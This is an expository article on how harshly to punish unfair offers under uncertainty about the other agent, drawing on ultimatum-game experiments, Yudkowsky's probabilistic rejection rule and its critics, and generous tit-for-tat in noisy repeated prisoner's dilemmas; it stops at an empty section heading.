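# How harshly to punish unfair offers when the other agent's decision procedure is uncertain

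## The question and the arithmetic of punishing under doubt

In bargaining and game theory, punishing an unfair offer means accepting a loss in order to impose one on the party that made it. The usual purpose is deterrence, since an agent that never punishes invites unfair offers. But an agent that punishes every apparent offence destroys value whenever the offence was an accident, an honest disagreement or a misreading. How severe the punishment should be therefore depends on what the punisher knows about the other side's decision procedure. This is whatever determines how the other side acts in a given situation, whether a program, a strategy, a fixed rule or a human's reasoning.

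Suppose a proposer suggests how to split $10, and a responder can only accept or refuse. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. The proposer offers $3. It may be exploiting the responder, but it may also sincerely think it deserves $7, have pressed the wrong key, or follow a fixed rule that offers everybody $3. Refusing costs the responder $3 and the proposer $7 in all of these cases, but the prospect of a refusal could have produced a better offer in only some of them.

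### Two games

The game just described is the ultimatum game. Werner Güth analysed it in 1976 and published the first experiment on it with Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze in 1982 (Güth and Kocher, *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, 2013). A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive amount, so a proposer who expects this offers the smallest amount possible. This is the standard prediction, but every division of the sum can be the outcome of a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by switching alone. For example, if the responder's strategy is to accept $5 or more and refuse anything less, the proposer's best offer is $5, and the responder never has to carry out the refusal.

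People do not follow the standard prediction. According to Falk's lecture slides *Experimental and behavioral economics*, 7 of the 21 offers in the 1982 experiment were equal splits, and the mean offer was 37% of the sum. When the subjects played again a week later, the mean offer fell to 32%, and responders rejected 5 of the 21 offers. In a meta-analysis of 75 experimental results, Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen found an average offer of 40% and a rejection rate of 16%. Güth and Kocher report that responders reject offers below about a third often enough that making such offers does not pay.

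The prisoner's dilemma is the other standard game. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3; if both defect, each gets 1; if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

Punishment requires repeated play, because in a single round neither player sees the other's move in time to respond. In the experiments reported in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber let each pair of subjects continue after every round with probability 7/8. Players who may never reach the next round have reason to value its payoffs less than today's, which economists call discounting. With a discount factor of 7/8, a point in the next round is worth 7/8 of a point now, a point in the round after that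 is worth 49/64, and so on. If a player answers one defection by defecting forever, the other side gains 2 points once by defecting, getting 5 instead of 3, but then gets 1 instead of 3 in every later round. At a discount factor of 7/8, those later losses add up to 14 points, which outweighs the 2-point gain.

Commitment means fixing one's response in advance in a way the other side can count on. Once the $3 offer has arrived, refusing it loses the responder $3. A responder that could bind itself beforehand to refuse such offers, and show the proposer it had, might have got $5.

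### What the punisher may not know

The four explanations of the $3 offer involve different kinds of doubt. Pressing the wrong key is an example of noise, an error that makes an action differ from what the agent intended or a report differ from what the agent did. Fudenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who claims, perhaps truthfully, to have been too busy or too sick to help. In their main experiments, a computer reversed each intended move with probability 1/8. Subjects learned when the computer had reversed their own move, but they saw only their partner's actual move, so they could not tell whether a partner who defected had meant to cooperate.

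Doubt about another agent's intentions or type remains even when every action comes out as planned. Güth and Tietz auctioned the two roles in the ultimatum game, and proposers paid about twice as much for theirs as responders did. Equal splits almost disappeared. Proposers offered about a third of the sum, or $3.33 out of $10, which, as Güth and Kocher note, matches the difference in price. A responder who recognises only equal splits as fair will see greed in that offer, where the proposer may see a reasonable return on the higher price. The two are not always easy to separate. When Hoffman and colleagues gave the proposer's role to people with better quiz scores, equal sharing weakened too, and the proposers showed a self-serving bias. A responder also cannot tell from a single offer whether the proposer is a stubborn type, which makes the same demand whatever the other side does, or an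 agent that would have offered more under pressure.

When the other agent is a program, the punisher may see every move exactly and still not know how the program's code would have responded to a different policy. Reading the code could settle that before any offer arrives, provided the code shown is the code that runs.

The kind of doubt the punisher has matters because more observation resolves only some kinds. A proposer who offers $3 a hundred times in a row is clearly not slipping, but it may still be greedy, principled or stubborn.

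### Punishments meant never to be used

If nobody ever made a mistake, the severity of a threat that deterred everyone would not matter, because nobody would have to carry it out. For the same reason, a Nash equilibrium can contain threats that no sensible player would carry out, as long as play never reaches the point where they apply. Reinhard Selten first addressed this problem by requiring that the strategies also form an equilibrium in every self-contained part of the game that remains to be played, a condition now known as subgame perfection. Some difficulties remained, and in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975) he proposed a stricter test, trembling-hand perfection.

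van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, sets out the construction. Wherever a player has to decide, there is a small probability ε of a slip, and a slip produces each available action with some positive probability σ. An action that the player intends with probability s therefore happens with probability

(1 − ε)s + εσ,

which is never zero. One looks for strategies that are best replies to each other given these errors, and then lets the errors shrink towards nothing. An equilibrium is perfect if such strategies converge on it along at least one sequence of shrinking errors. It need not survive every possible pattern of mistakes.

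Suppose a responder plans to refuse everything below $5. The proposer intends to offer $5 but slips once in a hundred games, and a tenth of the slips land on $3, so a $3 offer turns up once in a thousand games. The responder must then choose between $3 and nothing. If it cares only about money from this game, it should take the $3, so its threat to refuse fails the test. A punisher in a single ultimatum game needs something beyond the immediate payoffs to make refusal worthwhile, such as a binding commitment or a future in which it benefits from having refused.

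The trembling hand also matters for severity, because once every action can happen by mistake, punishments meant never to be used are sometimes used. Some of these are false punishments, which fall on agents that did nothing unfair on purpose. In Selten's construction, the harm from false punishment vanishes along with the errors. Where errors persist at a rate like one in eight, the harm persists too, and Fudenberg and colleagues note that this makes strategies that never forgive a single bad observation less viable.

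Selten's device also implies a way for a punisher to interpret an unexpected move. The article *Game Theory* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a player's act can differ from the decision behind it, so another player may treat the surprise as a slip and go on expecting sensible play. Theorists of forward induction disagree, holding that one should read a surprising move as part of a deliberate plan whenever some plan makes sense of it. In an example that van Damme discusses, a player gives up a sure payoff of 2 to enter a second game where the payoff can be 3, 1 or 0. The only sensible reason to do so is the hope of getting 3, and the opponent should reply on that assumption. A responder offered $3 has reason to pardon the proposer under the first reading but to be suspicious under the second, and neither reading can be right for every proposer.

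The responders in the experiments might themselves be trembling, refusing offers by mistake. Roger Myerson refined Selten's idea by assuming that costlier mistakes are rarer. On that assumption, responders would refuse $1 by mistake more often than $4, which fits the direction of the data. Güth and Kocher accept this but argue that it cannot account for how often people turn down substantial sums, which suggests that those refusals are intended.

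### How much punishment deterrence needs

Let unfair conduct gain an agent g compared with fair conduct. The punisher sees only a signal of the conduct, and the signal comes out bad with probability qU after unfair conduct and qF after fair conduct. After a bad signal the agent loses L. This is the severity of the punishment, and it counts the size of the loss, how long it lasts and the probability that the punisher carries it out. The agent then expects

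- g − qU·L from acting unfairly, and
- −qF·L from acting fairly.

Fair conduct is at least as good when g − qU·L ≤ −qF·L, which rearranges to

L ≥ g/(qU − qF).

What deters is the difference between the two probabilities, because an agent that expects punishment either way has little reason to behave. At the lowest severity that works, an agent that always acts fairly still expects to lose qF·L. Writing ℓ for the likelihood ratio qU/qF, which measures how many times more probable a bad signal is after unfair conduct, this loss comes to

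g/(ℓ − 1).

For a gain of g = 1 the figures are as follows.

| qU | qF | ℓ | Severity needed, L | Fair agent's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 1.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.33 | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.22 | 10 | 4.5 |

Between the top row and the bottom row, the severity needed grows eightfold and the fair agent's loss grows thirty-six-fold. Punishment still deters in the bottom row, in the narrow sense that an unfair agent would expect to lose 5.5, which exceeds the fair agent's loss of 4.5 by just enough to cancel the gain from unfairness. Suppose unfair conduct brings the agent 1 and takes 2 from its victim, a net waste of 1. Preventing that waste is worthwhile if the fair agent loses 0.125. At 0.75 it is doubtful, since the punisher usually loses something too. At 4.5 punishment destroys several times what it saves, and the parties would do better to put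 up with the unfairness. Doubt thus raises the severity that deterrence needs and lowers the value of deterrence. In repeated play, the fair agent's loss also limits how much cooperation can be worth.

L may also have an upper limit. A proposer gains $2 by offering $3 instead of $5, so a responder relying on a signal as poor as the one in the bottom row would have to impose a loss of $20, which no refusal in a $10 game can do.

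Economists use the same reasoning to study crime. *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* recounts that Gary Becker developed the economic model of deterrence in 1968 and that Harris added the conviction of innocents to it in 1970. If the innocent are never punished, qF is zero and the condition becomes L ≥ g/qU, so halving the chance of detection doubles the sanction needed. One of the central questions in Polinsky and Shavell's survey of law enforcement is how to adjust the sanction when the authorities catch violators only some of the time.

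Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) observe that, on the standard theory, convicting an innocent person harms deterrence exactly as much as acquitting a guilty one. The inequality shows why, since lowering qU by 0.1 and raising qF by 0.1 shrink the gap equally. But the two errors affect the fair agent differently. Suppose qU is 0.9 and qF is 0.1. If the punisher misses more offenders and qU falls to 0.8, the severity needed is 1.43 and the fair agent expects to lose 0.14. If it instead punishes more innocents and qF rises to 0.2, the severity needed is the same, but the fair agent expects to lose 0.29, twice as much. Rizzolli and Saraceno (2011), in *Better that ten guilty persons escape*, reach the similar conclusion that when punishment itself is costly, courts have reason to guard more carefully against convicting the innocent.

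The severity needed also depends on whether errors change the move itself or only the report of it. Both kinds of error weaken the signal, but only errors in the move also weaken the temptation to defect. In the experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues, cooperating cost 2 points, and the computer reversed one move in eight, whether the subject had chosen to cooperate or defect. Choosing to defect therefore gained only 1.5 points on average. The gap between the probabilities was 7/8 − 1/8 = 0.75, so the severity needed was 2, the same as with no noise. If the computer had garbled only the report of each move, defectors would have kept the full 2 points, and the severity needed would have risen to 2.67.

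This reasoning applies only to agents that respond to what they expect to lose. No value of L deters a genuine slip or changes what a stubborn type does. Punishing these agents is a loss with no benefit unless it changes what some other agent does, and sparing them requires telling them apart from agents that would have responded.

Theorists have proposed six answers to the question of how severe the response should be:

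- Under graded rejection, which comes from bargaining theory, the responder refuses an unfair offer with just enough probability that the proposer expects less from it than from a fair one.
- Work on repeated games recommends generosity where mistakes are common, which means sometimes cooperating even after the other side has defected.
- Deterrence theory follows the inequality above and calls for harsher punishment when unfair conduct is hard to detect.
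- A punisher can instead hold back until the evidence is strong, for instance by waiting for more than one bad signal, and keep severe punishment for those cases.
- In reputation models it can pay to punish at a loss today because later opponents will then expect the same treatment.
- Where agents can read each other's programs, each can base its response on the code itself, and a pair of programs is in program equilibrium when neither side gains by submitting a different one.

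## Rejecting just often enough that an unfair offer does not pay

A responder who refuses every offer below $5 deters proposers who know about this policy, but gets nothing whenever a proposer honestly thinks a lower offer is fair. The responder can keep the deterrence and lose less by rejecting lower offers more often, but only often enough that the proposer doesn't profit from making them. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed this in a 2013 post, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*.

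### Which unfair bargains to accept

In Yudkowsky's example, two agents play four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs given earlier, except that mutual defection gives each agent 2 instead of 1. They can read each other's source code, so each knows in advance what the other will agree to. If both agents cooperate throughout, they get (12, 12), and if both defect throughout, they get (8, 8). The first agent finds that the second will cooperate in three rounds and defect in one if the first cooperates in all four, which gives (9, 14). The first agent would gain a point over (8, 8) by accepting, but Yudkowsky thinks it should refuse, because agents that can foresee its acceptance will never offer it anything better.

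Both (12, 12) and (9, 14) lie on the Pareto boundary, the set of outcomes where neither side can do better without the other doing worse. The new part of the proposal concerns bargains that fall short of this boundary. Suppose the other agent sincerely believes that (11, 13) is fair and resents (12, 12) as much as the first agent resents (9, 14). These figures are illustrative, since the four-round game cannot quite produce (11, 13). Accepting (11, 13) would reward the other agent for its belief and give everyone else a reason to adopt it. Accepting (10, 11) would not, because the other agent gets 11 instead of the 12 it would have got from (12, 12). Both agents still do better than 8. The other agent can accept (10, 11) for the same reason, since it thinks the first agent deserved 11 and that agent gets only 10.

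The principle is to accept an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would have under the fair one. An agent could prepare fallback positions, such as (100, 100), (98, 99) and (96, 98), in which each step down leaves the other side with less, even if the agent loses more. The other agent does the same, starting from its own idea of fairness. They should meet somewhere unless one of them has a very skewed idea of what is fair. If they do not meet, they end up at mutual defection.

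The principle does not determine what is fair. Utilities have no common unit, so the payoffs alone cannot identify an even split, and Yudkowsky assumes that the agent has some notion of the fair point. He also warns that the other side must still lose by making an unfair offer once its other opportunities are counted. A proposer who can take its $10 to a new responder after every refusal, at no cost, will eventually keep $6, however often the first responder refuses.

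### The rule for a $10 offer

A responder in the ultimatum game cannot reply to a $4 offer with a slightly worse bargain for both sides, but by refusing at random it can reach results between those of accepting and refusing. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Ultimatum Game*, suggests that a responder who considers $5 fair should accept every offer of $5 or more, and accept a lower offer q with probability

p = (5/(10 − q))^1.01.

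A proposer who offers q keeps 10 − q if the responder accepts. With an exponent of 1, the proposer would expect (10 − q) × 5/(10 − q) = $5 whatever it offered. With an exponent of 1.01, it expects 5 × (5/(10 − q))^0.01, which is a little less than $5 and falls as the offer gets worse.

| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Proposer expects | Responder expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
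| $4 | 83% | $4.99 | $3.33 |
| $3 | 71% | $4.98 | $2.14 |
| $2 | 62% | $4.98 | $1.24 |
| $1 | 55% | $4.97 | $0.55 |

(For the $4 offer Yudkowsky gives the proposer $4.98, because he rounds the probability to 83% before multiplying.)

This is almost the least severe punishment that can deter an unfair offer. The responder sees the offer, so qU is 1, qF is 0, and the severity needed, g/(qU − qF), equals the proposer's gain. Offering $4 instead of $5 gains the proposer $1, and a 17% chance of losing $6 is an expected loss of about $1.01. A responder who always refuses $4 imposes a $6 loss to deter the same $1 gain.

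The lighter punishment does not produce better offers. A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation*, an essay about the rule, correctly objects that a calculating proposer would offer no more than it would to a responder with a firm threshold of $5, and that an optimistic one might make a low offer, hoping to get lucky. Graded rejection helps when the proposer offers $4 anyway, perhaps because it sincerely believes it deserves $6. Under a firm threshold, both sides then get nothing. Under the graded rule, the responder gets $3.33 on average, and the proposer gets almost exactly the $5 that the responder thinks it deserves. Yudkowsky points out that with firm thresholds, even two agents whose ideas of a fair share are $5 and $4.99 would get nothing.

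The same reasoning explains why he does not regard the refusals as revenge. *Probabilistic Negotiation* quotes a passage from his fiction in which teachers drill the rule into children and insist that it is not about hitting back harder when one is hit harder. The responder bases its refusals on how much the proposer stands to gain rather than on how much the offer offends it, which is what a vengeful responder would do. An offer of $1 is far more insulting than an offer of $4, yet the responder accepts it more than half the time. The passage adds that a low offer "could be an honest mistake". The responder does not have to decide whether it was, because the same refusals remove any gain from cheating and leave an honest proposer with about $5 on average.

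Refusing $4 still costs the responder $4 once the offer has arrived, which is the difficulty that trembling-hand perfection exposes. Yudkowsky answers it with logical decision theory, under which an agent chooses as though it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure matters, including in other agents' predictions. If the proposer predicted the responder's reply before making its offer, the responder's policy has already influenced the offer, so a policy of refusing can be worth having. He concedes that nobody has formally derived the rule from such a theory. A responder who doesn't accept the theory could get the same result by binding itself to the policy in advance.

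In either case the proposer has to know the policy, and a probability is harder to demonstrate than a threshold. A single acceptance of $4 is consistent with accepting 83% of such offers or all of them. In *Probabilistic Negotiation*, an employee who runs a risk team at a financial technology company describes telling their boss, before a performance review, how likely they were to stay after each rating. The probability was 100% after the top rating, 90% after an average one, 70% after a below-average one and 50% after being put on an improvement plan. The rating was average, and the employee rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die and stayed. The boss did not see the roll and had declined an offer to make it checkable. A commenter suspected that the method worked only because everyone involved was used to reasoning about risk, and that colleagues elsewhere would see it as a nasty trick and stop trusting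 the employee.

### How large the extra penalty should be

With an exponent of 1.01, the proposer loses about a cent by offering $4 instead of $5. Commenters on Yudkowsky's 2013 post mainly disputed whether the proposer should lose more than that, or nothing at all.

Stuart Armstrong proposed that each side should receive what the other side thinks is its fair share. If one agent considers (12, 12) fair and the other considers (11, 13) fair, the first gets 11 and the second gets 12. Neither can gain by claiming more, because its own claim does not affect what it receives. Armstrong argued that nothing could improve on this outcome as long as no player can get more than the other considers fair, and (11, 12) is better for both agents than (10, 11). If the agents are dividing $10, and the proposer thinks a fair split is $6 for itself and $4 for the responder while the responder thinks an even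 split is fair, his rule gives the proposer $5 and the responder $4, and wastes $1. The graded rule wastes an expected $1.68, because a refusal in the ultimatum game destroys the whole sum, and nearly all of the additional loss falls on the responder.

One commenter objected that a player under Armstrong's rule has no reason to be fair to the other side, because its payoff is the same whether it assigns the other player a generous share or a miserable one. The slightest noise in the agent or in the communication could therefore tip its choice either way. The commenter imagined "pirates", who choose whatever is worst for the other player when their own payoff is equal, and "petty sadists", who would give up a tiny amount to see the other player lose. Any penalty, however small, deters a pirate, but deterring a petty sadist takes a penalty larger than the amount it would give up to do harm.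 Another commenter noted that a player could also use Armstrong's rule for blackmail, by threatening to lower its idea of the other side's fair share, which it could do without reducing its own payoff.

The first commenter then concluded that if the agents are intelligent and can exchange their decision algorithms perfectly, the penalty can shrink towards zero and the outcome approaches Armstrong's. The less one agent can trust the other's algorithm, or the channel through which it learned about it, the larger the commenter thought the penalty should be. This argument is informal, but a simple example shows why noise would matter. A proposer whose estimate of its own expected takings is off by 20 cents will not notice a penalty of one cent. To make a $4 offer 20 cents worse for the proposer than a fair one, the responder has to accept it 80% of the time instead of 83%, so allowing for moderate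 errors requires only slightly more frequent rejection.

Larger penalties also hurt honest agents. A third commenter observed that if both sides use the method and sincerely disagree about fairness, they do best with no extra penalty. A formal version of the idea, called nonexploited bargaining, shows how quickly this harm grows. Scott Garrabrant described it in 2017, working with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon. Each player has a "fair set" of all the outcomes in which it does not feel exploited, which may include outcomes in which it exploits others. Whatever the others do, each player must have a response that keeps the outcome in its fair set, and these responses must vary continuously, in a technical sense, with the others' behaviour. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees that some outcomes belong to every player's fair set. The players pick one of those that cannot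 be improved for one player without hurting another.

In one example, two players cooperate with probabilities p and q and receive 2q − p and 2p − q. Full cooperation gives each of them 1, and mutual defection gives each 0. Each player thinks it should cooperate 90% of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give it 1.1 and the other player 0.8. Each also insists that for every point it falls short of 1.1, the other must fall at least 0.1 points short of 0.8. In the best outcome that both players consider fair, each cooperates with probability 23/30 and receives about 0.77.

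Replacing the 0.1 with a general penalty rate r gives each player

(0.8 − 1.1r)/(1 − r).

With no penalty, each would get 0.8, as under Armstrong's rule. At r = 0.1 each gets about 0.03 less, but at r = 0.5 each gets only 0.5. When two agents have equally self-serving ideas of fairness, a small penalty therefore guards against pirates and noise at little loss, while a large one destroys much of what they could have gained. The theorem takes the fair sets as given, so it cannot determine which rate to choose. It also doesn't always determine the outcome. If one player considers an outcome fair whenever it cooperates, many outcomes may qualify, and the procedure picks among them arbitrarily.

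### Responders who accept too much

The table above assumes that the proposer knows the responder follows the rule. A proposer who does not know this will consider all the responders it might be facing. Some may be doves, which accept unfair offers more often than graded rejection allows.

Yudkowsky supposes that most responders accept $3 with probability 70%, which gives the proposer an expected $4.90, while doves accept it with probability 90%, which gives the proposer an expected $6.30. If more than one responder in 14 is a dove, a proposer who cannot tell them apart does better by offering everyone $3 than $5. Under the formula itself, responders accept $3 with probability 71.2%, so a dove share of only 1.3% is enough to make the low offer pay.

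More generally, let a share x of responders be doves. For the average acceptance rate to stay below the 5/7 at which a $3 offer breaks even, the other responders have to accept with a probability below

(5/7 − 0.9x)/(1 − x).

This limit is 0.70 when one responder in 14 is a dove. It falls to 0.67 when 20% are doves, 0.59 at 40% and 0.44 at 60%. Above about 79%, no rule is enough, because the $3 offer pays even if every responder who isn't a dove always refuses it.

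So the severity needed depends on how well proposers can identify responders. A responder whose own policy is visible can ignore the doves and use the gentle rule. If proposers can't tell it apart from other responders, it has to make up for the doves' leniency, and at a dove share of 40% this means refusing at least 41% of $3 offers instead of 29%. Each refusal costs it $3, while every responder, including the doves, gets the better offers that result. An individual therefore has little reason to refuse more often unless it values the benefit to others. In the comments on his 2013 post, Yudkowsky argued that, for the whole population, the penalty must be steep enough that a few exploitable agents do not tempt everyone else to shift their idea of fairness. He expected the same reasoning to apply to a single agent that is uncertain whom it will meet, but he did not work this out.

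Human responders are harsher than the graded rule in most cases. The acceptance rates below are from Yudkowsky, who read the figures for reflective people off a graph. Reflective people are those who score high on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of problems whose intuitive answers are wrong.

| Offer | Graded rule accepts | People accept | Proposer expects from people | Reflective people accept | Proposer expects from reflective people |
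|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | 96% | $4.80 | 99% | $4.95 |
| $4 | 83% | 79% | $4.74 | 92% | $5.52 |
| $3 | 71% | 45% | $3.15 | 51% | $3.57 |
| $2 | 62% | 27% | $2.16 | 33% | $2.64 |
| $1 | 55% | 20% | $1.80 | 26% | $2.34 |

*Cognitive Control and Individual Differences in Economic Ultimatum Decision-Making* reports a similar pattern. Its roughly 400 participants accepted 98% of equal splits, 45% of 7:3 splits, 17% of 8:2 splits and 11% of 9:1 splits. People with higher reflection scores accepted more of the unfair offers (correlation 0.27).

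At $4 the average responder nearly follows the graded rule, and the proposer loses 6 cents by making the unfair offer. Below $4, acceptance rates drop much faster than deterrence requires. Yudkowsky suggests that people may follow something like a tit-for-tat rule, giving the proposer about as much in expectation as it tried to give them. The figures for $3 and $2 fit this well.

He also suggests that the harshness could make sense in a population with many doves. This could explain why some people refuse more often than the gentle rule requires, but it cannot explain the average. The 45% acceptance rate for $3 is an average over everyone in the sample, doves included, and an average just below 69% would have made $3 a worse offer than $5 for the proposer. Either people are punishing for some other reason, or they learned to punish in situations where proposers were harder to deter than in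 the laboratory.

The reflective responders make the opposite mistake at $4. They accept 92% of these offers, so the proposer can expect $5.52, 57 cents more than it gets from offering them an equal split. A reflective responder earns more from a given $4 offer than a graded responder would, but a proposer who knew it was facing a reflective responder would offer $4 every time.

### Proposers who do not take the rule into account

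Graded rejection works by changing what the proposer expects, so it has no effect on a proposer that sets its offer without considering the responder's policy. This is Anthony DiGiovanni's central criticism in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023). He disputes the claim that advanced AI systems would avoid conflict by following what he calls the Fair Policy, under which each system commits to a fair demand and rejects unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are.

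DiGiovanni argues that the policy solves the problem only if one of two things is true. The first is that virtually all capable agents adopt it. They might if they all reasoned alike, but agents that share a decision theory can still model the situation differently, notice different evidence and take different shortcuts. The best way to bargain also depends on the other party, so agents with different histories may learn to bargain differently.

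Alternatively, the other agent might observe the policy and choose its best reply. DiGiovanni asks why one should count on this, given that the fair agent refuses to adjust its own policy to the other side's demands because doing so would make it exploitable. The other agent can reason the same way, decide that many agents will give in to an unconditional demand, and commit to one before learning anything. In the dove calculation, demanding $7 from a responder who follows the formula earns the proposer only about two cents less on average than demanding $5, so even a small chance of meeting a dove makes the higher demand worth trying.

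DiGiovanni has a separate objection to the series of fallback positions. Suppose an AI called Clippy, which does not share human values, is bargaining with one called Friendly, which does. Clippy is confident that Friendly will back down rather than fight. If both adopt the fallback procedure, Friendly no longer has to fear a ruinous conflict and may open with a higher demand, so Clippy declines to take part. Friendly could promise not to raise its demand, but Clippy would have to verify what Friendly would have demanded in a situation that never arose, which he expects to be harder than verifying an ordinary commitment.

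The best reply came from a commenter on DiGiovanni's essay, who argued that extreme demands can be a bad idea even when agents reason differently. One agent may read the other's code and see that it will refuse, or may know from experience that most agents accept only roughly fair terms. DiGiovanni answered that an agent committed to a high demand is counting on the other side to reason this way and give in. He was also disputing only the claim that conflict would always be avoided. He expects extreme demands to be the exception, since more agents will accept fair ones, and he expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict overall.

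In a later essay, *Taboo “equilibrium”*, DiGiovanni explains more precisely why an agent might choose not to look. In his example, Alice has registered her bargaining program on a server, where Bob could inspect it before choosing his own. But Alice may have told her program to demand more if Bob looks, because someone who checks her demands first is probably planning to accommodate them. Looking lets Bob avoid conflict but risks a worse deal, so he may commit without looking if he is willing to risk conflict. Alice's schedule of refusals then cannot deter him, because he never sees it.

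DiGiovanni also argues that "not wanting to be exploited" does not by itself justify a policy, and that policies should be judged by their expected consequences. Graded rejection does fairly well by that standard. Suppose some proposers know the responder's policy and make whatever offer suits them best, while the rest offer $3 regardless. A responder who follows the formula gets $5 from the informed proposers and an expected $2.14 from the others. One who refuses everything below $5 gets $5 from the informed proposers and nothing from the others. One who accepts everything gets $3 from the uninformed proposers but only $1 from the informed ones, if offers come in whole dollars. Graded rejection always does better than the firm threshold here, and it does better than accepting everything if at least 18% of proposers are informed.

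## Forgiving more when mistakes are common

A refusal ends the ultimatum game, but in a repeated game the other player can retaliate against a punishment, so a single mistake can lower both players' payoffs for many rounds. The usual remedy is generosity, which means sometimes leaving an unfair move unpunished.

### How one slip becomes a feud

Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Anatol Rapoport suggested the strategy, and according to *Evolutionary games on graphs* it became famous by winning the computer tournaments of the political scientist Robert Axelrod. It punishes one defection with one defection. Suppose two tit-for-tat players, A and B, are cooperating, and A defects by mistake in round 2.

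| Round | A | B | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | defects by mistake | cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | cooperates | defects | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | defects | cooperates | 5 | 0 |

In round 3, A copies B's cooperation while B copies A's defection. They swap roles every round after that, so each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3.

Only another mistake can end the feud, and it may make things worse. In every round of the feud, one player means to cooperate and the other means to defect. If the one who means to defect slips, both cooperate and go on cooperating. If the one who means to cooperate slips, both defect and go on defecting. From either state, a slip by either player starts the feud again. When both kinds of slip are equally likely, the pair therefore spends half its time feuding, a quarter in mutual cooperation and a quarter in mutual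 defection. During the feud A exploits B as often as B exploits A, so each of the four outcomes occurs a quarter of the time, and each player averages

(3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25.

*Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* points out that two players who chose their moves by tossing a coin would do equally well.

The error rate does not appear in this result because rarer slips make every phase last longer without changing its share of the total. This is why Molander (1985) found, in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, that tit-for-tat deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low levels of noise. But the result is a long-run average, and short games are less affected. If 1% of moves go wrong, two players can expect about 50 rounds of cooperation before the first slip, so a pair that plays only ten rounds will usually lose little.

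The balance between the two kinds of slip matters more than their frequency. Two tit-for-tat players' average score falls to 1.89 points a round if intended cooperation fails twice as often as intended defection, according to a formula in *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case* (Núñez Rodríguez and Neves, 2015). Sigmund's chapter *Direct Reciprocity*, in *The Calculus of Selfishness* (2009), gives a reason to expect such an imbalance: people who want to help may lack the funds, but people who don't want to help rarely do so by accident. If only cooperation can fail, the two players eventually defect forever and get 1 point a round.

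### How much forgiveness is safe

Molander's remedy is to add some unconditional generosity. Generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after the other side has cooperated, and cooperates with probability q after it has defected. Write T for the payoff from defecting alone (5), R for mutual cooperation (3), P for mutual defection (1) and S for cooperating alone (0). Molander's recommended q, as Núñez Rodríguez and Neves state it, is close to the smaller of

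1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P).

With these payoffs the two limits are 1/3 and 1/2, so the punisher should forgive at most a third of defections.

The limit of 1/3 protects against an opponent that defects now and then. Such an opponent gains T − R = 2 points by defecting once. If it then goes back to cooperating, the generous player punishes it with probability 1 − q, and it loses R − S = 3 points when punished. Defecting brings no average gain as long as 3(1 − q) is at least 2, so q can be at most 1/3. The limit of 1/2 protects against an opponent that always defects. That opponent gets 5 when the generous player forgives and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 4q, which exceeds 3 once q is above 1/2. Because generous tit-for-tat reacts only to the last move, no opponent can do better against it in the long run than by always cooperating, always defecting or alternating, so the two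 limits cover every possible strategy.

| Generosity q | Two generous players each get, with 1% errors | Constant defector gets | Alternating defector gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| 10% | 2.91 | 1.40 | 2.65 |
| 20% | 2.95 | 1.80 | 2.80 |
| 33% | 2.97 | 2.33 | 3.00 |
| 50% | 2.98 | 3.00 | 3.25 |

(The figures for defectors ignore errors.)

A little generosity recovers most of what tit-for-tat loses to mistakes. Raising the forgiveness rate from 20% to 33% adds only 0.02 points a round but removes the penalty for alternating. When errors are this rare, a punisher has little reason to forgive at a rate near the limit.

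Noise is a reason to forgive, but it doesn't make unlimited forgiveness safe. The payoffs set the limit on forgiveness, and rare errors barely change it. In the model of Núñez Rodríguez and Neves, where tit-for-tat players make errors and generous ones do not, a 1% error rate raises the limit from 0.333 to 0.340.

Delay lowers the limit much more, because the defector gains its 2 points now and is punished later. With a discount factor of 7/8, the highest safe generosity falls from 33% to 24%, and with a discount factor of 2/3 it falls to zero.

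Frequent errors can lower it too. Sigmund analyses a simpler game, in which each player can pay a cost c to give the other a benefit b. If a player cooperates with probability p after cooperation and q after defection, cooperating with it pays when

b(p − q) ≥ c.

This is the deterrence inequality again, with c as the gain from unfair conduct, b as the loss that punishment imposes and p − q as the gap between the two probabilities. Forgiving defections and misreading moves both narrow the gap. With b = 3 and c = 1, a punisher that reads every move correctly can forgive up to 67% of defections. If it misreads one move in eight, the gap shrinks by a quarter and the limit falls to 56%.

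*Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity* reports a similar constraint on generosity when players let their treatment in one relationship affect how they act in another. The more common this crosstalk is, the less generous a group can be and still resist a single player who always defects. The level of generosity that gives cooperators the largest advantage over the defector is zero without crosstalk, rises as crosstalk becomes more common, and then falls again.

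### Forgiveness needs a population that punishes

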